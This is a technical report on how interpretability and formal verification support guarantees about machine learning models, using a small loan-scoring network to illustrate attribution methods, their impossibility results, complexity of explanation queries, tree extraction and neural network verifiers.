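# Interpretability methods for robustness, stability and behavioural guarantees of machine learning models

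## What it means to guarantee a model's behaviour

Interpretability research tries to make the workings of machine learning models understandable to people. Its best-known tools explain one output at a time. If a model refuses a loan or flags an X-ray as suspicious, for example, they score each part of the input by how much it contributed to that output. People who rely on a model also need to know whether its output will stay the same when the input, the setting or the training run changes, and how sure they can be of that. In *Interpretability techniques*, a guide from the University of York, Ward distinguishes retrospective understanding, which establishes what went wrong after a harmful decision, from prospective understanding, which helps to predict and prevent the next one.

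Explaining a model's decisions does not guarantee how it will behave. A lender could explain every refusal correctly and still not know whether a modest rise in debt would reverse its approvals. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons, or notice of the right to them, according to commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. The European Union's AI Act covers explanation and reliability in separate articles. *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, in the law firm Mishcon's copy of the text, gives people adversely affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". The Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". It takes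 effect in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

### The loan model

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of simple steps called layers. The numbers that go in, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel, are the input features. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes a common kind of network in which each layer is either affine or ReLU. An affine layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds constants. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer applies max(0, z) to each number z, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The numbers that the layers produce along the way are called activations. Researchers also use "feature" to mean a pattern in the activations, though they usually call this an "internal feature". Training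 adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

A network small enough to check by hand makes the rest concrete. A lender scores applicants on three features, each between 0 and 1, which can stand for income (x1), debt (x2) and length of credit history (x3):

s = x1 + 0.1·x3 − 4·max(0, x2 − 0.5) − 0.3

The lender approves when s is above 0. An applicant at (0.8, 0.4, 0.5) scores 0.8 + 0.05 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.55 and gets the loan.

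The simplest explanation of that approval is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes by a tiny amount. It is 1 for income, 0.1 for credit history and 0 for debt, because the ReLU term stays at zero until debt passes 0.5. (Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, builds on the gradient.) The gradient is exactly right for tiny changes, but if debt alone rises to 0.7, the penalty is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, the score drops to −0.25 and the lender refuses. The lender starts refusing once debt reaches 0.6375. Credit history has a positive gradient, yet it could never cause a refusal alone for this applicant, since losing all of it would lower the score by only 0.05.

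How much change can the approval survive? Let every feature move by up to some amount ε at once. The worst case is that income and credit history fall by ε while debt rises by ε, which gives

s = 0.55 − 1.1ε − 4·max(0, ε − 0.1)

Up to ε = 0.1, the debt penalty stays at zero and the score falls slowly to 0.44. Beyond that point, the score is s = 0.95 − 5.1ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.95/5.1, or about 0.186. No smaller change, in any combination of features, can reverse the approval. Extrapolating linearly from the gradient would have put the limit at 0.55/1.1 = 0.5, more than two and a half times the correct value.

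### Robustness, stability and distribution shift

The figure of 0.186 is a robustness radius. A model is robust at an input if its output stays the same, or nearly so, for every input within a stated distance or set of changes. De Palma and colleagues write this condition for a classifier as y(x′) = y(x) for every x′ in C(x), where y is the predicted class and C(x) is the set of allowed altered inputs, often all points where no feature differs from x by more than ε. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a condition, and it either finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

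Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a more general definition with four parts: a target that should remain stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of permitted changes and a tolerance for how far the target may move. For the loan applicant, the target is the approval, the modifier is the three features, the domain is every shift below 0.186 and the tolerance is zero. Nobody can check a claim that omits any of these parts. The definition also covers changes to the population of inputs or the training procedure. The rest of this report usually uses "stability" for this wider property and "robustness" only for changes to the input.

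Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of an image classifier that learned to predict "cow" from grass, a shortcut that fails outside the training distribution. Freiesleben and Grote describe a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many images from clinics in Thailand because of the lighting. They also describe a loan model that was fair across groups at first but after some months set higher interest rates for marginalised groups, because more privileged applicants had learned to game it.

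A robustness radius gives little protection against such shifts because they can move inputs well outside it. A model's output can also stay the same but become wrong. A model that diagnosed COVID-19 from a dry cough and loss of smell in 2020 could return the same outputs for those symptoms in 2022, after new variants had made them less common. For banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, recommends monitoring whether a model still performs as expected as clients, data and markets change. It also accepts interpretability measures as one way to assess a model's design where reviewing the underlying theory is impractical. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI.

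### The output, its explanation and the retrained copy

A small change to an input can alter the explanation of a model's output while leaving the output almost unchanged. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched for small input changes that would alter the explanation as much as possible. They measured instability as the largest ratio, over nearby inputs, of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. In one test, an image classifier labelled a photograph a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. After a barely visible change to the photograph, the label was the same and the probability was 0.7307, but the map of which pixels mattered looked very different. Methods that query the model repeatedly around an input, such as LIME and SHAP, tended to be less stable than gradient-based methods.

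The loan model has the same trait. Raising debt from 0.49 to 0.51 barely moves the score, from 0.55 to 0.51, but the gradient for debt changes from 0 to −4. This change in the explanation seems accurate, since the model does start to respond to debt at that point. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave open whether an explanation should be steadier than the model it describes. They think it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every quirk, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data may not.

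The reverse case is more dangerous for anyone who wants a guarantee about behaviour. The loan model's gradient is identical everywhere below x2 = 0.5, so the explanation is stable there but doesn't reveal the penalty at higher values. Freiesleben and Grote cite work in which researchers made LIME and SHAP produce any explanation they liked by altering a model only in regions without data. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the properties that researchers ask of explanations and finds that different works call the same property "robustness", "stability" or even "fidelity". In that literature, a "robust" method is usually one whose explanations change little, which doesn't show whether the model's own behaviour is stable.

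Explanations can still reveal problems that checks on outputs miss. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) constructs a reliable model and a compromised one with the same coverage, accuracy and calibration, so no certificate based on predictions can distinguish them. A certificate based on explanations can, and the two models also differ in accuracy once deployed. The subject here is whether a model's output stays the same, so the stability of an explanation matters only where it bears on that.

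Retraining is also a problem, because a proof about the original model does not carry over to the retrained one. Suppose retraining the loan model changes its penalty from 4 to 2. The two versions agree on every applicant whose debt is 0.5 or less, and if the lender's records contain nobody else, the lender cannot tell from the data which is right. At (0.8, 0.7, 0.5) the original refuses and the retrained model approves, with a score of 0.15. The retrained model's robustness radius at the original applicant is also different, about 0.242. Researchers call this problem underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes how models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on out-of-distribution inputs, often only because of the random seed.

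*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in medical imaging. Its main experiments covered 20 combinations of dataset and network design, with 50 copies of each that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Only two of the 1,000 models could be statistically distinguished from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models. These figures count an image even if only one copy differs from the rest, so two copies picked at random would disagree less often. On the ultrasound images, a larger and more accurate network also raised the share with unanimous predictions by 12.8 percentage points.

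Similarly accurate models do not always disagree this much. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) compared many similarly accurate models of reoffending and found that they agreed on individuals substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. Their models were simple and interpretable, which may account for part of the contrast with deep networks for images. Explanations can differ even when predictions agree, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that two models of indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. A guarantee therefore applies to only one set of weights and has to be checked again after retraining, unless its proof covers the whole training procedure.

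### Six kinds of support

A guarantee here means a claim about a model's behaviour over a defined set or distribution of inputs, together with the kind of support the claim has. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) rank verification methods from 0 to 10. Ad hoc tests are at level 1, automated searches for failures are in the middle, and sound bounds on the probability of failure, including formal proofs, are at level 9. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. They regard only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees. Much interpretability research falls below level 8 but still has value, and a six-level scale sorts it better.

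| Kind of support | What it establishes | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over a region | Every input in a stated region gets the same output | One input in the region with a different output |
| Proof of average performance | Accuracy, or another average over a stated distribution, is at least some value | An exact calculation that puts the average below that value; a single failure is not enough |
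| Statistical bound | With stated confidence, failures over a stated distribution are rarer than some rate | A larger independent sample from that distribution with clearly more failures |
| Estimate without proof | A value worked out from the weights or other evidence, with no theorem to limit the error | A measurement well away from the estimate |
| Experimental forecast | A prediction, fixed in advance, about data the forecaster has not used | Results on that data that contradict the prediction |
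| Observation in use | What a released system has done so far | A documented case that contradicts the record |

The loan model shows the difference between the first rung and the third. If the applicant's region is widened from 0.186 to 0.2, the proof fails, because the score at the corner (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) is −0.07. Refusals fill only about 0.2% of the region, so someone who tests 300 random points will more often than not see 300 approvals, and can then state with 95% confidence that the refusal rate is below 1%. That statement is true, but the model still refuses an applicant in that corner. It also depends on drawing the points uniformly from the region. In a recession, incomes fall as debts rise, which pushes real applicants towards the part of the region where the refusals are. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) applies the same distinction to explanations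 that consist of a set of features. "Hard" stability means that no small addition to the set changes the prediction, and "soft" stability measures how often the prediction stays the same after such an addition.

Even a fully proven average gives any individual a weaker guarantee. If applicants were spread evenly over all possible values, integrating the loan formula would give an approval rate of about 44.5%. This is a theorem, so no single surprising refusal could overturn it, but it is not useful for predicting the approval rate of a different mix of applicants.

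Weaker guarantees rest on an understanding of the model rather than a proof. An analyst could estimate the approval rate for real applicants from the weights by assuming that income and debt vary independently, but the estimate would be wrong by an unknown amount if they do not. The analyst could also predict from the ReLU term, before running any test, that approvals will start to turn into refusals somewhere above a debt of 0.5. Such a prediction earns trust if tests confirm it, because it could have been wrong. In large networks, nobody can find such a term just by reading the formula, so researchers look for circuits, the parts of a computation that they think produce a behaviour, or train sparser replacement networks that are easier to interpret.

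Observing a model in use tests the real system, but it takes a great deal of observation to support a claim about future behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a safety driver's intervention. This suggests that failures probably occur less than once in a million miles, but 95% confidence in that rate would require about three million such miles. Even then, they add, the inference could fail if other drivers got used to the cars and drove more aggressively around them. Deliberate attacks are even harder to account for. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

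A proof avoids these problems only if its assumptions hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and concludes that the methods available at the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. The region a proof covers can also be very small. *FAME* (2026) notes that even networks trained for robustness may have provably safe regions that span only a few pixels on demanding tasks such as ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs.

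## What theory says explanations can and cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, using the explanation of one prediction to infer how changing a feature would affect the output can be no more reliable than guessing. The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used attribution methods. People often expect a feature with a high score to matter if it changes, and a feature with a score near zero to make no difference. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that drew this kind of conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patient survival.

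### How SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide up a score

Both methods compare the model's output at an input x with its output at a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of reference inputs. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline b to x and averages the gradient along the way. The attribution of feature j is

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

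The integral is the average gradient for that feature along the line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes along the line. If the baseline is a distribution, the method averages the result over that distribution.

SHAP starts with every feature at its baseline value and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. Feature j's attribution is the change in output when j switches, averaged over all the orders in which the features could switch. With p features, and v(S) for the average output when the features in S have switched and the rest have not, this is

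SHAP_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of features that leave out j.

Completeness and linearity make these scores attractive. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output at the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough along the line.

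The loan applicant at (0.8, 0.4, 0.5) scores 0.55, and a baseline of zero for every feature scores −0.3, so the attributions must add up to 0.85. Because the loan model is a sum of one-feature terms, every complete and linear method gives the same attributions: 0.8 for income, 0 for debt and 0.05 for credit history. Debt gets zero because its penalty is zero at both 0 and 0.4. Yet a rise of 0.2375 in debt is enough to reverse the approval. Income would have to fall by 0.55 to reverse it, and no change in credit history alone could do so.

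If the lender deleted the debt penalty, the applicant's attributions would still be 0.8, 0 and 0.05, even though debt would no longer affect anyone. Attributions can also change when nearby behaviour does not. Suppose the lender instead added a second penalty, −5·max(0, 0.1 − x2), for people with almost no debt and so no record of repaying it. Nothing would change for anyone with a debt of 0.1 or more, and the applicant's robustness radius would still be 0.186. But the baseline score would fall by 0.5, which would raise the attribution of debt from 0 to 0.5. This positive attribution suggests that more debt would help the applicant, but more debt could lead the lender to refuse the loan.

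### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues frame the user's problem as a hypothesis test about how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its value in x. The null hypothesis is that the output follows one pattern over that interval, such as rising with the feature. The alternative is that it follows a different pattern, such as falling. The user sees only the attribution and must decide whether to reject the null hypothesis, using a rule that may be randomised.

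Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. A perfect test scores 1 on each. Someone who ignores the model and rejects with a fixed probability τ gets a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. The theorem shows that for every complete and linear method, and every rule for interpreting its scores,

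specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule beats random guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline gives some weight to values of feature j outside the interval of interest, which a single training example there can satisfy. It also assumes that the class of possible models can combine any pattern inside the interval with linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this because they are piecewise linear.

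The proof uses the same trick as the second penalty in the loan model. It starts with a model that is a sum of one-feature functions. Inside the interval, f_j follows the pattern in question, and outside it, f_j continues as a straight line with an adjustable slope. By linearity, the attribution of feature j depends only on f_j, and by completeness, it equals f_j(x_j) minus the average of f_j over the baseline. Changing the slope changes that average, so a suitable slope can produce any attribution. Two models, one rising near x and the other falling, can therefore both have an attribution of zero, and a user who sees only the attribution has to treat them alike.

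This is a worst-case result, and the models in the proof are built for the purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. For curves of the form axⁿ − x, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they compared the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. The signs disagreed for between 25% and 50% of the curves, given a baseline over which xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1. (The proof also needs the baseline to have a mean of zero, a condition missing from the proposition.)

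They then tested trained networks on eight datasets. Five were tabular, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and abalone age. The other three were the standard image sets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained 10 networks and picked 20 test inputs. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded how the output responded. They then checked whether the attributions could have predicted two things: whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

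SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum, but a user could not have known this in advance. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over nearby points) did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did so on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect this is because the networks trained on tabular data had learned simpler functions. Single pixels are also an unusually fine unit for explaining an image, so the tabular results are more informative.

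### Where attributions work, and what to do elsewhere

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where all these methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. It also does not rule out the plain gradient, which correctly shows whether the output of any differentiable model is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for such small changes, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline.

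For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the loan applicant, raising the debt in steps of 0.05 produces a refusal on the fifth attempt, at 0.65. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, random queries can detect sensitivity to a feature without false alarms, and the chance of missing it shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. In one example, a user asks whether a 5% change in 10 features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1%. If it can, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this at least 90% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this approach suits questions about a few features.

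Other kinds of explanation have a similar weakness. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) represent what the user already knows about the model as a set of functions that it could be. Seeing a prediction narrows the set, and an explanation may narrow it further. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the number of ways in which the remaining functions could label a random sample of other inputs. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, neither gradients nor counterfactuals (altered inputs that get a different outcome) are informative. If the user knows only that it is a decision tree of unspecified depth, neither SHAP nor anchors (simple rules that hold for most inputs near the one in question) are informative.

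These explanations become informative once the user also knows that the model is simple. For SHAP and anchors, it is enough to know a limit on the tree's depth. For gradients, the user needs to know a limit on how steep and how curved the function is, and for counterfactuals, a limit on how fast the output can change. A lender who knew that a model's gradient could not change abruptly could rule out a hidden penalty like the one on debt. The loan model's gradient can change abruptly, but the lender could not learn this from the gradient alone.

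Retraining further limits what explanations can guarantee. When features are correlated and equally useful, equally good models may rank them in opposite orders. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can match each model, stay the same across retraining and put every pair in order, because a fixed order must contradict one of two models that disagree. They also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. Averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models cuts reversals to below 1%, but it reports interchangeable features as tied. The average also describes a group of models, while a lender usually deploys only one.

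A high importance score is not evidence that the feature itself carries information about the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes how SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but can help a model cancel out noise in other features.

### Which models can be checked exactly

Instead of inferring a model's behaviour from scores, one can put an exact question to it and compute the answer. How long this takes depends on the type of model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared decision trees, linear classifiers and multilayer ReLU networks, all with yes-or-no features. (Their results for trees also cover a slightly larger class, free binary decision diagrams.) They studied four questions about a decision:

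- Minimum change: can changing at most k features reverse it? This is robustness, with distance counted in features.
- Checking a sufficient set: if certain features keep their values, does the decision stay the same whatever the others do?
- Smallest sufficient set: is there a set of at most k features that passes this check?
- Counting: with some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval?

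For the loan applicant, income and debt together are a sufficient set, because fixing both keeps the score at 0.5 or above whatever the credit history. Neither is sufficient alone, since a debt of 1 or an income of 0 would lead to a refusal. The smallest sufficient set therefore includes debt, which had an attribution of zero, and leaves out credit history, which had a positive attribution.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
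|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient set | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the running time grows moderately with the size of the model. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, in that they would remain difficult even with an instant solver for NP problems. #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists, are also thought to be harder than NP-complete problems.

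The algorithms for the easy cases are short. The minimum change in a tree can be found by working up from the leaves and recording, at each branching point, the fewest features that would have to change to reach a leaf with the opposite decision. In a linear classifier, each feature makes a fixed contribution to the score, so the minimum change can be found by ranking the contributions that support the decision and flipping those features, largest first, until the decision changes. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient set. Trees have no such ranking, and although checking any one set is quick, there are exponentially many sets. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest is NP-hard for decision trees. For networks, even checking a single set is hard.

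Counting approvals is hard even for linear classifiers, because it amounts to counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit, a standard #P-complete problem. An efficient algorithm can approximate the count for a linear classifier, but probably not for a network. Depth also seems to make networks harder to analyse. For networks whose weights have few digits, the minimum-change question is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6, under a standard type of assumption in complexity theory.

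These are worst-case results, so a verifier may still finish quickly on a particular network. They also do not show how large a network has to be before verification becomes impractical. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to measure how readable a model is to a person. Their results do show why no model type can be called interpretable without qualification, since trees are better for counting and linear classifiers are better for finding small sufficient sets.

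### Questions about one decision and about the whole model

All four questions concern a single decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied explanations that must hold for every possible input. A set of features is globally sufficient if, for every input, its values determine the decision whatever the other features are. For linear classifiers, finding the smallest such set is harder than finding the smallest sufficient set for a single decision, going from polynomial time to coNP-complete. The global problem is easier for trees, where it takes polynomial time, and for networks, where it drops from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete.

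A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, but a model has only one minimal globally sufficient set. An algorithm can find that set by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time, and the order does not affect the result. For a network with n features, this takes about n calls to a verifier, though each call may be slow.

A globally sufficient set may be uninformative, because it can leave out a feature only if that feature never affects the outcome for any input. In the loan model, the set contains all three features. Even credit history is needed, because it decides the outcome for an applicant with an income of 0.25 and no debt, whose score ranges from −0.05 to 0.05 depending on that history.

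*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies sets of features that preserve the decision with at least a stated probability. This weaker requirement gives smaller sets, but it makes the search harder for a single decision, because fixing an extra feature can lower the probability. Suppose an approved applicant has no credit history, and any features not fixed are spread evenly over their ranges. The chance of approval is about 44.5% with nothing fixed, but falls to about 41.1% when credit history is fixed at zero. An algorithm that drops features one at a time can therefore stop too early, and even finding a minimal set is NP-hard for trees.

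This cannot happen if the probability is an average over all inputs. Fixing more features then never lowers it, so dropping features one at a time works. With a fixed dataset in place of the true distribution, the search takes polynomial time for any model, including neural networks. Bassan, Huang and Katz also show that an algorithm can get within a constant factor of the smallest such set, while no bounded approximation is possible for single decisions. However, the guarantee is much weaker because it covers the average over one dataset and may fail for any particular person in it.

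### Copying a network into a tree

Since trees are easy to check and networks are not, one option is to train a network, copy its behaviour into a tree and verify the tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) did this for control policies. A policy is a rule that chooses an action, such as moving a paddle left, in each state of a system. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

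The simplest way to copy a policy is to record what the network does and train a tree on the recordings. But the tree will make small mistakes, which lead it into states that the network never visited and the recordings do not cover. An older algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the copy play and asking the network what it would have done in each state that comes up. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, adds information about which states matter most. It repeats these steps:

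1. Run the current policy (the network itself in the first round) and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there, and add it to the dataset.
3. Resample the dataset, choosing each state with a probability proportional to the reward that the worst action there would lose.
4. Train a new decision tree on the resampled data.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in validation. The weighting in step 3 uses the network's Q-function, its estimate of the total future reward from each action in each state. In many states any action will do, so a small tree can differ from the network there without losing much reward. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost in copying, but only for a version of the method that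 does not use trees. For trees the weighting is a heuristic, so the tree's quality has to be measured.

They then verified three kinds of property. For Atari Pong they computed robustness radii, where the radius at a state is its distance to the nearest leaf with a different action. Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of states, so this distance can be calculated exactly and quickly. The calculation took under 3 seconds for each of five random states. Reluplex, a leading verifier for neural networks at the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states with a comparable network, and timed out after an hour on the fifth. These radii show only that the tree's action is stable near those five states. Proving that the tree plays well would require a mathematical model of the game.

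Bastani and colleagues did have such a model for a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. They extracted a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests, then used Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to check whether the ball could ever get past the paddle. Z3 found that if the ball begins close to the side of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Either adding one node to the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle fixed the problem, and in both cases Z3 then proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses. The proof covers games of any length, because it shows that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. It assumes a minimum vertical speed for the ball.

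The third system was cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. A tree with 3 nodes got a perfect score, and Z3 proved that it keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten time steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability in the control engineer's sense, meaning that the system returns to its goal after a disturbance. Neither the tree nor the neural network had this property, although both had perfect scores. They got a provably stable tree only by having it copy a classical controller instead of the neural network. That proof covers starting states within 0.03 of the goal in every variable, and it also approximates the physics.

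All these proofs apply only to the tree. VIPER does not ensure that the tree and the network choose the same action in every state, and in the simplified Pong game they do not. The original network did not make the mistake that Z3 found in the tree, but Bastani and colleagues point out that it might make others that nobody has found. Anyone who wants to rely on the proof therefore has to deploy the tree instead of the network.

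### Using readable models from the start

If the tree is what gets deployed, the network may be needed only as a teacher. The statistician Cynthia Rudin made a broader version of this argument in 2019. Günther and colleagues report that she called for an end to explaining complex models after the fact, because such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". A small tree or a short scoring formula needs no separate explanation, and a reader can work through it by hand.

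The usual reply is that methods like SHAP work on any model, so getting an explanation doesn't require giving up accuracy. How much accuracy a simpler model would lose varies by task. Bastani and colleagues lost nothing by using a decision tree for Pong. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, their tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of about 4%. But that tree had 9,757 nodes, so much of the loss was in readability.

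A model can be easy to verify but impossible for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER on these grounds, because one can always extract the rules behind an action, but nobody can carry out a deep tree's computation themselves. The "decision complexity" proposed in *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) is one way to compare how hard models are to follow. It counts the nodes of a tree, the nodes of all the trees in a forest, or the connections in a neural network. By this measure, the verified cart-pole tree scores 3 and the half-cheetah tree scores 9,757.

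Researchers have since tried to get better performance from smaller trees. *MoËT* (2019) uses a mixture of several small trees, designed to remain verifiable, and outperformed VIPER on two standard control tasks, Acrobot and Lunar Lander. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) optimises the tree directly instead of copying a network, and shows that VIPER's trees do not make the best trade-off between size and performance.

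Readable models also need readable inputs. The Pong tree took the position and speed of the ball and paddle as input, while the network it learned from took the image on the screen. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* notes that many later systems use another neural network to pick out the objects in an image. A proof about the tree then holds only if that network's output is correct. For tasks like recognising a tumour in a scan, there may be no short list of measurements to give a tree.

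The results of Günther and colleagues weaken the reply about accuracy, because they show that explanations of single predictions may be uninformative for exactly the complex models that people want to keep. They also suggest a compromise, since a complex model's explanations can be informative even if the model is not readable, as long as someone can establish a limit on how sharply its output changes.

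## Proofs that part of an input fixes the output

A verifier can prove that a neural network gives the same output throughout a region of inputs without first copying the network into a decision tree. If some features are fixed across that region while the rest vary, the proof also explains the output, because it shows that the fixed features are enough to determine it.

### How a verifier works

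ReLUs make these networks hard to analyse because each one can either pass its input on unchanged or output zero. Fixing which of these two cases holds for every ReLU makes the whole network a linear function, whose lowest value over a simple region is easy to find. An exact verifier can therefore check each combination of cases in turn. The loan model has one ReLU and so two combinations, but a network with 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰.

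Exact verification is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that avoids this growth for every network. The reason is that ReLUs can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, max(0, a + b − 1) equals 1 only if a and b are both 1, and 1 − a reverses a. A network can encode any logical formula in this way. A verifier that always finished quickly could then decide quickly whether any formula has a solution, which is the original NP-complete problem. (If inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, extra ReLUs can rule those values out.)

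Verifiers save time by bounding the output instead of calculating it exactly. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, bounds each number in the network, layer by layer. For example, one version of the loan model has a second penalty, −5·max(0, 0.1 − x2), for people with almost no debt. If income is fixed at 0.8, credit history is fixed at 0.5, and debt ranges from 0.05 to 0.6, the high-debt penalty is at most 0.4 and the low-debt penalty is at most 0.25. Subtracting both from 0.55 gives a lower bound of −0.10, which fails to prove approval. The true minimum is 0.15, because the two penalties never apply to the same person.

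Linear bounds keep track of such connections. If the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the ReLU's output is at most

u(z − l)/(u − l)

which is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. Methods such as CROWN enclose each undecided ReLU between lines like this one, and so obtain a bound on the output that is a linear function of the inputs. For the two penalties, this gives

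s ≥ 0.55 − (8/11)(x2 − 0.05) − (5/11)(0.6 − x2)

The right-hand side is lowest at x2 = 0.6, where it equals 0.15. This proves approval for the whole range of debt.

In deeper networks the errors from these lines build up, and the bound often falls below zero even when the property is true. The leading verifiers then turn to branch and bound, which De Palma and Urban describe as a loop:

1. Search the region for a counterexample, usually by following the gradient towards a different output. If one turns up, stop, because the property is false.
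2. Compute a lower bound on the gap between the predicted class's score and the highest rival score.
3. If the bound is above zero, this part of the problem is finished. Otherwise, pick an undecided ReLU and split the problem in two, with the ReLU's input at or above zero in one half and below zero in the other.
4. Repeat until every part is finished or time runs out.

In the loan example, splitting the range of debt at 0.5 would have let even the interval method complete the proof. If debt is at least 0.5, the low-debt penalty is zero and the score is at least 0.15. If debt is below 0.5, the high-debt penalty is zero and the score is at least 0.30. In a large network, each further split can double the number of parts, so verifiers run with a time limit and sometimes return no answer.

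### What verifiers can handle

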